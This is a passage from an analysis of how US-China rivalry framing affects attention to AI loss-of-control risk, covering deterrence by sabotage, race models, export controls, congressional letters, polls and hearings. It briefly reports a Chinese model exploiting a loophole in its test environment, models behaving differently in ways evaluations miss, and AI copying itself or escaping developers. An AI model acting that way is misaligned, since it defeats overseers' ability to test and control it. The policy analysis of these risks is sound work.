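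### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make loss of control part of an argument about deterrence, in which one country's carelessness gives another a reason to attack.

Suppose the United States begins a crash project to build superintelligence and dominate everyone else. Officials in Beijing can see that if the project succeeds, the Americans will either keep control of the AI and have China at their mercy, or lose control of it and endanger every country, including China. Beijing has a reason to stop the project in either case, so it doesn't need to know which is more likely.

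China also has the means to sabotage the project. Its agents could secretly degrade the AI's training, hack the project or, at the extreme, damage its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think such sabotage is fairly easy compared with protecting a huge project from it. Washington can foresee this, so it has a reason not to start the project. The same reasoning applies to a Chinese project and American sabotage. The researchers call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

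They say the superpowers are already in this position, but that keeping it stable would take work. In their view, each government should make clear which actions would provoke which responses. Countries should also build data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people, and let their rivals see enough of what happens inside to know that nobody is rushing to gain dominance.

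As evidence that states think this way, they note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The precedent shows that governments consider preventive attacks but may well back down.

If officials accepted the argument, they would have to pay attention to loss of control, which ordinary race talk doesn't require. They could no longer treat winning as the safe outcome, and they would have to see poor safety at an American company as a possible cause of conflict with China. An American president could try to calm fears of domination by promising not to use AI aggressively, but only evidence that the system was under control could calm fears of an accident.

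But fear of domination is enough to support the argument. An official could accept deterrence and prepare cyberattacks on Chinese data centres without ever considering whether anyone can control the AI inside them.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence differs from racing, since both countries would slow down, but objects that deterrence risks military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike. This conflicts with Aschenbrenner's wish to lock down American AI companies, because better security would leave China fewer ways short of a missile strike to stop them.

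### Model weights and chips

Even officials who care only about China might adopt measures that reduce the risk of losing control. One is protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough chips can use to run the model. Aschenbrenner warns that if China stole the weights of an AI able to do AI research, it could set that AI to improving itself, perhaps with less caution than the Americans would have used. Better security would leave fewer people in a position to make a fatal mistake. It might also make it harder for an AI to copy itself to outside machines, though this benefit may be small because an AI working inside a company is already past most of the defences against outsiders.

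Another is keeping track of chips. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to monitor shipments, check inventories and use chips that report their location. Their main aim is to keep powerful AI from terrorists and small hostile states, which both Washington and Beijing want. But the same records would be useful if the two countries agreed to slow down. A plan that Axios' *First look* (2026) described in July calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, with development spread over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Verification would require a way to detect whether either side was secretly training a larger model, and a list of chip locations would be an obvious place to start.

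Export controls are harder to judge. They limit what Chinese companies can do. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. But the controls have gaps. American prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Chinese companies can legally rent banned chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Even a perfect chip ban would not directly make American AI easier to correct or stop, so the safety case for it depends on what Americans do with the extra time.

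### Time bought by a lead

Shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei told Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk in an interview that the standard objection to AI safety laws was "absolutely correct". The objection is that China will jump ahead if America slows down. If the two countries are level, he said, it is rational for both to keep going, and each has to fear both the other's power and the other's mistakes. He proposed making the objection false by getting America further ahead.

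A country can increase its lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Amodei acknowledged that speeding up leaves less time to be careful, but argued that export controls widen the gap without using up that time. If America were two years ahead, it could spend six months making sure its own systems were safe and still be well ahead. He added that this "may be futile".

Aschenbrenner had also argued that a longer lead would leave America more room for safety. With a two-month lead, he wrote, Americans would have no margin and would race into superintelligence, but with two years they could stop for six months at the most dangerous point or move much of their computing power from improving AI to making it safe. He thought that once America was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting safety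 rules. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and also thinks safety talks with China would go best from that position. Amodei warns that chip controls can't gain more than a few years, because China will eventually make its own chips.

These writers agree with the critics of race talk that a close race makes people careless. They want to fix this by making the race less close.

### A model of the race

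Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled an AI race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each decides how careful to be. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and describes the result as a race to the bottom on safety.

Each team has a *capability*, c, which is how good it is at building AI. It chooses a *safety level*, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The *lead*, D, is the difference in capability between the top two teams.

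The last parameter is *enmity*, e, also between 0 and 1, which measures how much a team hates losing to a rival. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if its rival wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers losing to the rival as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. The leader chooses a safety level s. The follower can accept defeat, in which case its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, or it can overtake by being less careful. To overtake, it has to set its own safety level below s − D, so its expected payoff is slightly less than s − D. Overtaking is worthwhile only if

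s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it raises its safety level to D/e and stops there, or at 1 if D/e is larger than 1. In other words,

s = min(1, D/e), and the probability of disaster is 1 − s.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the follower could win with a level just under 0.5. That is better than the 0.4 the follower would expect from letting the leader win, so the follower would overtake, and the world would get the more dangerous AI.

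| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |

In the model, doubling the enmity raises the chance of disaster from 40 to 70 percent, and doubling the lead as well brings it back to 40. Both sides of the debate can therefore use the model. Chip controls should increase the lead, as Amodei hopes. But speeches about an enemy who must not win could increase the enmity, and so could the controls if Chinese leaders see them as an attempt to hold their country back.

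One option is to keep export controls but drop the hostile talk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes roughly this position in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, where he agrees with Amodei about the controls but thinks that "an aggressively adversarial framing" will not lead to good outcomes. It is unclear, though, whether Congress would support strict controls without the hostile talk. If such policies pass because they are presented as being about China, it may be hard to protect the US lead without adding to the hostility.

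### What the model leaves out

The model can show whether a change raises or lowers the risk of disaster if its assumptions hold, but several of them are doubtful. Its numbers are also not measurements. D is in the same units as safety, so nobody can put an eight-month lead into the formula and get a probability of disaster.

The most important objection is that a company deciding how long to test a model looks at its nearest competitor, and for the leading American companies that competitor is American. A chip ban can put OpenAI a year further ahead of DeepSeek without widening its lead over Anthropic. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites related work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting an industry among more competitors shifts its resources towards speed. Amodei recognises this problem and says that laws and industry standards can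 manage the race among companies in democracies. The safety case for export controls therefore depends on domestic laws that Congress has not passed.

The model also assumes that teams know how to be safe and only have to decide whether to make the effort. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects that assumption. It argues that nobody understands these systems well enough to control a superintelligence, so it makes no difference whether the "good guys" build it first. On that view, six months of extra care would be worth very little, though it could still be worth a lot if researchers are close to solving the problem.

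Both teams in the model also understand the danger. If the follower instead doesn't believe in it and abandons safety entirely, the highest safety level at which the leader can still win is D, the size of its lead. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is then 70 percent, however little the teams dislike each other. So an American who wants to use a lead to be more cautious has a strong interest in persuading Chinese researchers and officials that loss of control is a real danger, and hostile language could make that harder.

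Finally, the teams choose their safety levels once and can't respond to each other during the race. Fudenberg and Koh allow for responses in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI and a disaster would end both firms' profits. They found that evenly matched firms can both pause, provided they haven't gone too far beyond what safety research can handle. Past that point they race. Patience, greater danger and faster safety research all make pausing more likely, though even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race. This counts against the claim that only a large lead allows caution, because two equal competitors can pause when the danger is great enough and they take it seriously.

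A bigger lead may also make the losing side more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this effect. The paper also analyses a simple version of its game, in which each player is either always safe or always unsafe. When the maximum risk of disaster was below about 52 percent, the only stable outcome was for both players to be unsafe. Above 92 percent, the only stable outcome was for both to be safe. In between, either outcome was stable. These thresholds depend on the game's payoffs, but they suggest how high the risk may have to be before it outweighs the wish to win. In the older model, a reckless follower that loses does no harm, but a real Chinese company that was a year behind could still release a dangerous AI.

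### Whether anyone would spend the lead

A country with a lead doesn't have to use it for caution. It might go faster and get further ahead, and much of the writing in favour of a lead is vague about this. Anthropic's *2028* ends with three recommendations: closing the gaps in chip controls, stopping Chinese companies from copying American models, and promoting American AI abroad. None of them involves setting aside time for safety. In the scenario that Anthropic hopes for, the American lead is still growing in 2028. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz similarly criticised Amodei's January essay for not discussing how to build the capacity to slow down if that became necessary.

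The American lead grew in 2026, which makes the year a rough test of how American companies use a lead. Late in the year, the best American models were improving faster than the best Chinese ones, as one would expect if American companies were using their advantage to speed up. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a company can improve its models and its safeguards at the same time, and the American companies may have been more careful than they would have been with a Chinese rival close behind.

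The best reply is that a lead makes caution possible without guaranteeing it. If China really is a year behind, a senator can vote for mandatory safety testing without fearing that a few months' delay will let China take the lead. Amodei's June essay fills in what the May paper left out, and Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside it. But senators respond to the lead they believe the US has. People who argue for chip controls have to keep saying that China is close behind, or the controls would not seem urgent. To use the lead for caution, they would have to convince the same senators that it is comfortable. After years of hearing that China is close, senators may never believe them.

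Belief in powerful AI could also persuade a government to build it as fast as possible. Five months after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, the USCC recommended a programme for AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues answer this concern well by arguing that an open bid for dominance would invite sabotage. Aschenbrenner answers that Beijing will notice what AI can do whether or not Americans talk about it, so silence would only leave America unprepared. That is plausible, but it assumes that China's leaders will want to race once they understand AGI. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares Anthropic's confidence on such points to religious faith and accuses the company of refusing to consider contrary evidence.

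Rivalry language has not been very effective at winning the measures these writers want most. Amodei wrote in January that American policymakers had largely rejected both stricter chip controls and modest regulation of AI, and he blamed the trillions of dollars at stake. The argument about China did not stop Nvidia's H200 sales there, so it may not help much with loss of control, which has less to do with China.

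Amodei seemed to think that a slowdown would require stronger evidence of the danger. In the interview with Schneider, he said that a convincing demonstration that AI threatened civilisation might persuade even two rival superpowers to slow down, but that no such evidence yet existed. He told people who wanted a pause that producing it should be their "number one task".

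## The case that the effect depends on how the rivalry is described

On the third view, talk of rivalry with China covers several different stories, not the single message that most of the arguments so far assume. People who believe different stories will want different policies. Robert Entman's account of framing offers a way to tell the stories apart, by the problem each one describes and the remedy it implies. A story's effect on attention to loss of control depends on whether the problem it describes could include an American AI system that nobody can stop.

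### Four stories about the same two countries

The most familiar story is that the United States must win. "We are in a new Cold War," John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, said in June 2025, The Independent reported. He was opening a hearing whose full title ends with "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", according to the official transcript, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). A year later Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that America could "stay ahead in this race" if it kept its best chips from China. According to Office of Senator Banks' *U.S. In ‘Indefinite’ AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026), Mast and a colleague described the race as "indefinite". In a race without an end, the leader never reaches a point where it can stop without risking its lead, which is a problem for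 anyone who hopes to use that lead to make time for safety. The danger in this story is that China might get ahead, which doesn't include an American company losing control of its own AI.

Other people say that both countries are racing towards something neither can control. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, analysts warned in September 2026 that the race for supremacy risked driving humanity "off a cliff". (Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told Congress in 2025 that this race was separate from the ordinary economic and military one.) Loss of control is central to this description, but so is the claim that China is running the same race, which Chan's testimony about factories and hospitals puts in doubt. Someone who accepts the danger but doesn't believe that the two governments can cooperate may well decide that America should try to win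 the race and hope for the best. AI companies make a similar argument when they say that they cannot stop alone.

Another way to describe the rivalry is to locate the danger in the rival's carelessness. A November 2026 joint congressional report on Chinese AI models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) warns that the models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". A safety researcher might say the same about any advanced model, including American ones. But the report's recommendations begin with building an American alternative and finding out where Chinese models are running, and its foreword compares the models to Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment, which Congress later had to pay to remove. Replacing a Chinese model with an American one solves the problem as the report describes it, but doesn't help if the American model also behaves badly in ways the evaluations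 miss.

Describing China as careless about AI can have more useful results. In August 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, wrote to the administration about the weak safeguards of the Chinese model Kimi K3. He used them to argue that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, "cannot be without a leader" (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked why the White House had reportedly removed two people from CAISI's leadership and stopped it from publishing assessments of AI models. He also asked why CAISI had taken down documents about its testing agreements with technology companies. A testing centre with a director and permission to publish would also be useful for examining American models, so this complaint about China supported an institution that could help with loss of control.

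Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, also worries about Chinese systems but doesn't present American ones as the solution. She notes that Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in the closed environment where testers were examining its hacking skills, and that DeepSeek's chief executive co-wrote a paper describing the behaviour of AI agents as potentially "untrustworthy". Since American agents have caused similar trouble, she wants companies and researchers in the two countries to share information directly.

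Each government can accuse the other of being careless about safety. A week before the September summit, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) described roughly this situation, with each country seeing the other as the problem. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in a Jewish World Review column, expects that without more openness both sets of leaders will assume "that the other side is sacrificing any action on safety". If they do, each will have a reason to hurry, even if both are being careful.

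The last framing is that the two countries share a danger. As Khanna said in September, "Neither the US nor China wins if humans lose control of this technology." People can accept this without believing that China is racing to superintelligence or that its engineers are reckless. They can also want America to stay ahead, because rivals can compete while sharing an interest in avoiding the same danger.

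Part of the third view is true by definition. Shared-danger framing always mentions loss of control and must-win framing usually doesn't, so anyone who sorts speeches this way will find more attention to loss of control in the shared-danger group. People who already worry about the risk will also choose the words that express it. Showing that the wording has an effect would require evidence that it changes what listeners think or do.

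### Khanna's letters to Chinese companies and American intelligence

Khanna's letters of late September 2026 mix these stories more thoroughly than any speech. He had already asked DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to join American AI companies in slowing the development of the most advanced systems until safeguards caught up. None replied by his September 22 deadline, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026). The next day he held a hearing on a binding agreement with China, and on September 29 he released new letters to the three companies' chief executives.

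He asked whether the companies were building, or meant to build, AI capable of *recursive self-improvement*, in which a system improves itself and the improved version then does the same. He wanted to know what would stop people from losing control of such a system, and whether the companies were developing a "kill switch" in case that happened. He also asked about their plans and timetables for AGI or superintelligence, and how they tested models before release, including whether they used computers cut off from outside networks. Finally, he asked whether they would let independent inspectors in and work with American experts on ways to verify an international agreement.

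The same letters accused the companies of involvement in human rights abuses and censorship, of supporting China's military and intelligence services, and of illicitly training their models on the outputs of American ones. Khanna then cited the companies' earlier silence, writing that by refusing to take part, they "only strengthen the case for a binding and enforceable AI treaty". A supporter of the must-win story could have used the same silence to argue that talking to China is pointless and America should speed up.

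Khanna also wrote to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, asking for formal assessments of how well the United States could respond if someone lost control of an advanced AI system, and of what Xi Jinping and the Chinese Communist Party understand about catastrophic risks from AI, including misalignment. He urged the intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring China's leading AI labs. The treaty he has in mind would ban recursive self-improvement and allow outside monitoring of labs (Barbu, 2026, *DeepSeek, Alibaba și Moonshot AI primesc cereri privind siguranța sistemelor*). Khanna admitted that such a treaty was unlikely soon and that the companies probably wouldn't answer him in full.

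These letters count as argument because Khanna uses loss of control as the reason for a specific policy, but they are requests and don't amount to action. The first intelligence assessment is probably the request most likely to produce a result. American agencies report to Washington, and a finding that the government had no plan for an AI that escaped its developers would matter just as much if those developers were in San Francisco.

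The companies' silence is weak evidence about the effect of wording. They missed the September 22 deadline before Khanna sent the harsher letters, so those letters can't have caused them to miss it. A Chinese company also has good reasons not to describe its research plans to a member of a congressional committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party, even if he asks politely.

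The harsh criticism may have been meant mainly for Americans. Bernie Sanders was accused that spring of helping Chinese propaganda, a charge that is harder to bring against someone who has just accused China's best-known AI companies of helping its military. Hostile language may therefore make a cooperative proposal somewhat easier to defend at home. It may also make the proposal harder to accept in Beijing, where officials could see "monitoring" as spying and the proposed treaty as a way to hold China back. The effect of Khanna's letters on either audience is unknown.

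### A politer letter with less about control

On September 18, eleven days before Khanna released his letters, Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs sent a different kind of letter. All three are senior Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and 26 other Democrats signed with them. They wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, asking for a sustained dialogue with China on AI safety that would begin at the following week's meeting between the two governments. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists what they wanted the dialogue to achieve:

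- shared standards and red lines for AI safety
- a permanent channel for use in an AI emergency, and for reporting strange events
- steps against the spread of advanced AI capabilities to third parties
- contact between American and Chinese researchers on safety

In the passage they chose to publicise, their only criticism of China is that "there is much we disagree on". They say that "our nations are also vulnerable to the same AI risks", which is the mildest form of shared-danger framing. But the risks they spell out are a deadly pathogen, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure and destabilised societies, and they add that people could misuse a model far from where it was trained. Loss of control comes in less directly, through the warning AI researchers had given the week before and the proposed channel, which would be useful if an AI escaped.

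So the politer letter says less about loss of control than the hostile one. This counts against a simple version of the third view, that friendly language about China brings attention to the risk and unfriendly language drives it away. How politicians talk about the Chinese government is partly separate from whether they choose to mention uncontrollable AI.

The Meeks letter had the more practical advantage of going to people who could act on it. Rubio and Bessent could put AI on an agenda, whereas the chief executive of DeepSeek could not sign a treaty. All eleven Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP said they made a similar appeal to President Trump on September 23. Only Democrats signed the two appeals, which is a weakness because a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate.

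### What the Cold War precedent supports

Moolenaar used the phrase "a new Cold War" to convey urgency, but people who favour an agreement can also use it to support their case. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals, but they still cooperated against shared dangers. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, they agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. During the crisis, messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive, at a time when a misunderstanding could have started a nuclear war.

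The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. Ronald Reagan, who had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, agreed with Mikhail Gorbachev to eliminate all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and inspectors from each had visited the other's bases to check. Neither leader had to pretend that the rivalry was over. At their first meeting, in 1985, they had declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Khanna makes the same point about losing control of AI.

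This history shows that rivals can reach agreements, but it doesn't show that hostile language is harmless. Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks in November 1983, the year of the "evil empire" speech, when new American missiles began to arrive in Europe. The treaty came only after the Soviet Union had a new leader and relations had improved. The missiles probably mattered more than the speech, but the sequence doesn't support the view that harsh words helped.

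The comparison with AI also has several weak points. After Hiroshima, nobody in Moscow or Washington needed persuading that nuclear weapons could destroy a city. Many officials still doubt that people could lose control of AI, and each government can suspect the other of exaggerating the danger to gain an advantage. Inspectors could count missiles and watch crews cut them up, whereas AI weights are files that somebody can copy. Large training runs need chips and electricity, which are easier to detect, but an inspector who finds a data centre still has to work out what it is doing. Governments owned the missiles, while private companies own the leading AI models.

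The two countries' unequal positions also make a deal harder. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must therefore be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed over twice as many missiles as the United States because it had more of them. Under an equivalent AI deal, America would have to give up the most because it has the most advanced models, and a president who had spent years promising to win would find that hard to explain.

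A host on the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026) mentioned another Cold War model, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, five countries could keep nuclear weapons and everyone else was asked to do without them. The model might appeal to Washington and Beijing because both would be among the privileged few, and it matches the Meeks letter's request about third parties. But keeping dangerous AI away from other countries would do little about an AI that escapes from an American or Chinese laboratory.

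If an AI system escapes control and starts attacking computers abroad, a hotline would let the country where it started explain that this was not an act of war. A hotline can't do more than that, because the leader who calls may have no way to stop the AI, whereas in 1963 the leader at each end could order his own forces to stand down. It also doesn't help if the other side won't answer. Thorbecke points out that Beijing declined the Pentagon's call during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, a bad sign for the incident channel that the September 2026 summit produced.

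### A randomised test from 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested the effect of wording directly in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published by the Center for the Governance of AI in 2019. They gave randomly chosen people different messages about a US-China AI arms race, then asked everyone the same questions. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for the study in June 2018, four and a half years before ChatGPT.

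Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with both countries spending billions on AI for uses such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and hacking. One group read nothing more. The other three each read an additional text, and Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* gives the full wording:

- The nationalist text said that some military and industry leaders wanted the government to invest much more to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo comparing China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
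- The war-risk text warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they didn't fully understand and couldn't control, with catastrophic accidents as a result. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition over AI was the likeliest cause of a third world war.
- The common-humanity text gave the same warning about control, word for word, but ended with Stephen Hawking. He said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, or could do good if people managed it properly.

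People then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even at the cost of some American advantages. The results below are weighted to represent the adult population.

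| Text | People | Invest in military AI: agree / disagree | Cooperate with China: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra text | 510 | 49% / 14% | 49% / 16% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48% / 17% | 46% / 19% |
| War risk | 493 | 46% / 20% | 50% / 16% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% / 13% | 51% / 15% |

Only one of the six possible effects was statistically significant. Among people who read the war-risk text, agreement with military investment was 3 points lower, and disagreement 6 points higher, than in the group with no extra text. Zhang and Dafoe put the decline at 27 percent, which sounds much larger but seems to refer to the fall in the average score, from about 0.61 to about 0.45 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The Center for the Governance of AI's *Executive summary* says more modestly that the text "slightly decreases" support. Even this could be luck,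 because with six comparisons at the usual threshold, there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one will look significant when no message has any effect.

If the effect was real, the warning about uncontrollable AI probably didn't cause it, because the common-humanity text contained the identical warning and had no effect. The war-risk text also mentioned Musk and a world war, so its readers may have been reacting to the thought of fighting China, or to Musk as the messenger.

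The nationalist text also had no statistically significant effect on support for military AI or for cooperation. Critics of race talk might have expected it to raise the first and reduce the second. This is some evidence against the idea that adding a nationalist paragraph makes people less open-minded. It is weaker evidence about race talk in general, because every group, including the comparison group, had just read that an arms race was beginning.

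People's answers to the two statements were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, where −1 would mean that everyone who favoured one opposed the other. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* gives a correlation of −0.12 among readers of the war-risk text, so they were slightly more inclined to see the two as alternatives. Most people evidently found it possible to want both a stronger military and cooperation with China, which is close to Khanna's position.

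The experiment does not settle whether race talk helps or hurts attention to loss-of-control risks. Its questions covered military spending and cooperation, but not whether readers had become more worried about losing control of AI. Participants were members of the public who gave their views after reading one short text, whereas a congressional aide may hear the must-win story every week for years. The experiment also dates from 2018, when an AI that escaped human control was purely hypothetical. An updated version would need one group to read about advanced AI with no mention of China, and a separate group to read each of the four stories. All participants, ideally including some legislative staff, would then rank the risks and choose between policies.

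### Asking voters to choose between safety and the lead

In several more recent opinion polls, people had to weigh safety against competition with China. Change Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter regulation of AI even when told it might mean giving up the American lead to China.

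Other polls seem to point the other way. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that Americans care strongly about keeping an edge over China. In July 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* found that a more moderate 43 percent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI.

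These results are compatible because someone can think American leadership is very important and still accept losing some of it in return for safer AI. RAND and Pew asked how much people value the lead, while Change Research asked what they would give it up for.

The answers a poll offers also affect its result. An earlier poll of 1,040 Americans, reported by Time, offered development with guardrails as a "third path" between holding AI back and letting industry do as it liked. According to the pollsters, people overwhelmingly chose it. In the same poll, 63 percent wanted to ban exports of powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14 percent disagreed. A politician could truthfully cite the poll as evidence either that voters want caution or that they want to keep AI away from China.

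None of these polls measures the effect of framing, because every respondent was asked a question that mentioned China. To measure it, a pollster would have to leave China out of the question for half the sample and compare the two groups' answers. "Stricter regulation" is also much broader than loss of control. A voter might choose it because of worries about jobs, children or electricity bills.

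Another problem with asking people whether they would give up the lead is that many don't think America has one. Pew found that Americans were three times as likely to say China was more advanced in AI as to say the United States was, although a large share weren't sure. In fact, the United States was ahead in 2026. A voter who believes China is already ahead may see little to lose from regulation, or may think America can't risk any more delay, and the question about giving up the lead can't distinguish between these views.

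Polls can still affect how politicians treat loss-of-control risks. A legislator who thinks voters fear losing the lead to China may keep quiet about safety, but the Change Research result suggests that voters are less likely to punish her for speaking up than she might think.

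## Whether hearings about China leave room for loss of control

Official transcripts record what members of Congress said about AI, in what order and in answer to whom, so hearings are a good test of these views. If rivalry framing crowds out loss of control, hearings about competition with China should contain less discussion of the danger than other AI hearings. If the framing creates urgency, they should contain more discussion, or at least more serious discussion, in which members cite the danger as a reason to act. And if the effect depends on the story people tell about China, hearings on China should differ a good deal from one another.

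Seven hearings between May 2023 and September 2026 are relevant to this question. Only the earliest was about AI in general, so the comparison group is small, though a study of five later hearings in the same series helps.

### Sam Altman before two Senate committees

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified at two of the seven hearings, almost exactly two years apart. The first was a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, titled "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence". In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the three senators' opening statements mention China once, in passing, and never mention loss of control. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, played an AI-generated imitation of his voice, then listed disinformation, housing discrimination and fraud among the harms to worry about. He described the loss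 of huge numbers of jobs as his "biggest nightmare".

Later that morning, Blumenthal read out an old warning of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered him about jobs. This exchange counts against the view that talk of China crowds out attention to loss of control, because Blumenthal took the warning to be about jobs even though hardly anybody was talking about China.

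Altman came closer to discussing loss of control when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write. He proposed a new agency to license the most capable AI systems, with safety tests that could include whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. The next day, the think tank CNAS (2023) noted his support for licensing. Pillsbury, a law firm, names four senators from both parties who backed the idea of a federal AI agency at the hearing, but Congress did not create the agency. Altman's proposal counts as argument because it used a test for loss of control to support a policy.

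On May 8, 2025, with Republicans now in control of the Senate, Altman testified to the Commerce Committee at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The hearing was meant to examine how removing regulatory barriers could speed up innovation and secure American dominance, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025). In his opening statement, Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race". He complained that President Biden's executive order had "cast AI as dangerous and opaque", and he compared official guidance documents for AI engineers to something out of Orwell.

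Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, disagreed with Cruz about standards but shared his goal. She was "all for winning" and wanted government standards to help American companies move faster and sell more abroad. The two opening statements mention China seven times and never mention loss of control, according to the transcript, Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). Tiber Creek Group's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the whole hearing, lists copyright and wireless connectivity among the topics but not loss of control. The summary could easily have left out a passing remark, but it probably would have included a serious discussion.

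Altman's position had changed too. Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the industry needed standards from NIST, the government's standards agency. Three said yes, but Altman replied "I don't think we need it", adding that it could be helpful, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). Such standards require much less of a company than a licence does. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the session a "notable shift in posture" for Altman and some other industry leaders, who urged senators to take a hands-off approach.

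The race with China isn't the only possible reason Altman turned away from regulation. The chair in 2023 was asking for rules, the chair in 2025 was asking how to remove them, and OpenAI had become a far bigger business in between. Altman may have been telling each committee what it wanted to hear. If so, the chair's framing still mattered, because it affected what a very well-informed witness chose to volunteer.

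### China in hearings about something else

The 2023 hearing was the first of six that the Judiciary subcommittee held on AI over two years. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all six, covering 15 hours of recordings and 21 witnesses. She sorted the testimony in passages of about three lines to find recurring ideas about AI, and three stood out. Industry witnesses said that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that nobody could stop its development, and that American companies were building it in line with American values. Senators then repeated all three ideas. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism".

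Rivalry with China came up even in hearings on other subjects. At the first one, Senator Chris Coons worried that China was designing AI to reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party. At another, on election deepfakes, the head of the company Deep Media warned senators against copying China's approach to regulation. Because China comes up at least briefly in every AI hearing, it is harder to compare hearings about China with the rest.

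Loss of control is not among Leach's three themes. That is weak evidence of how often it came up, because she was looking for ideas that served the industry and regards much of the talk about AGI as hype. Someone who sorted the same 15 hours of hearings by the dangers discussed might well have found many mentions of loss of control. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists worried about uncontrollable AI, both testified at the second hearing.

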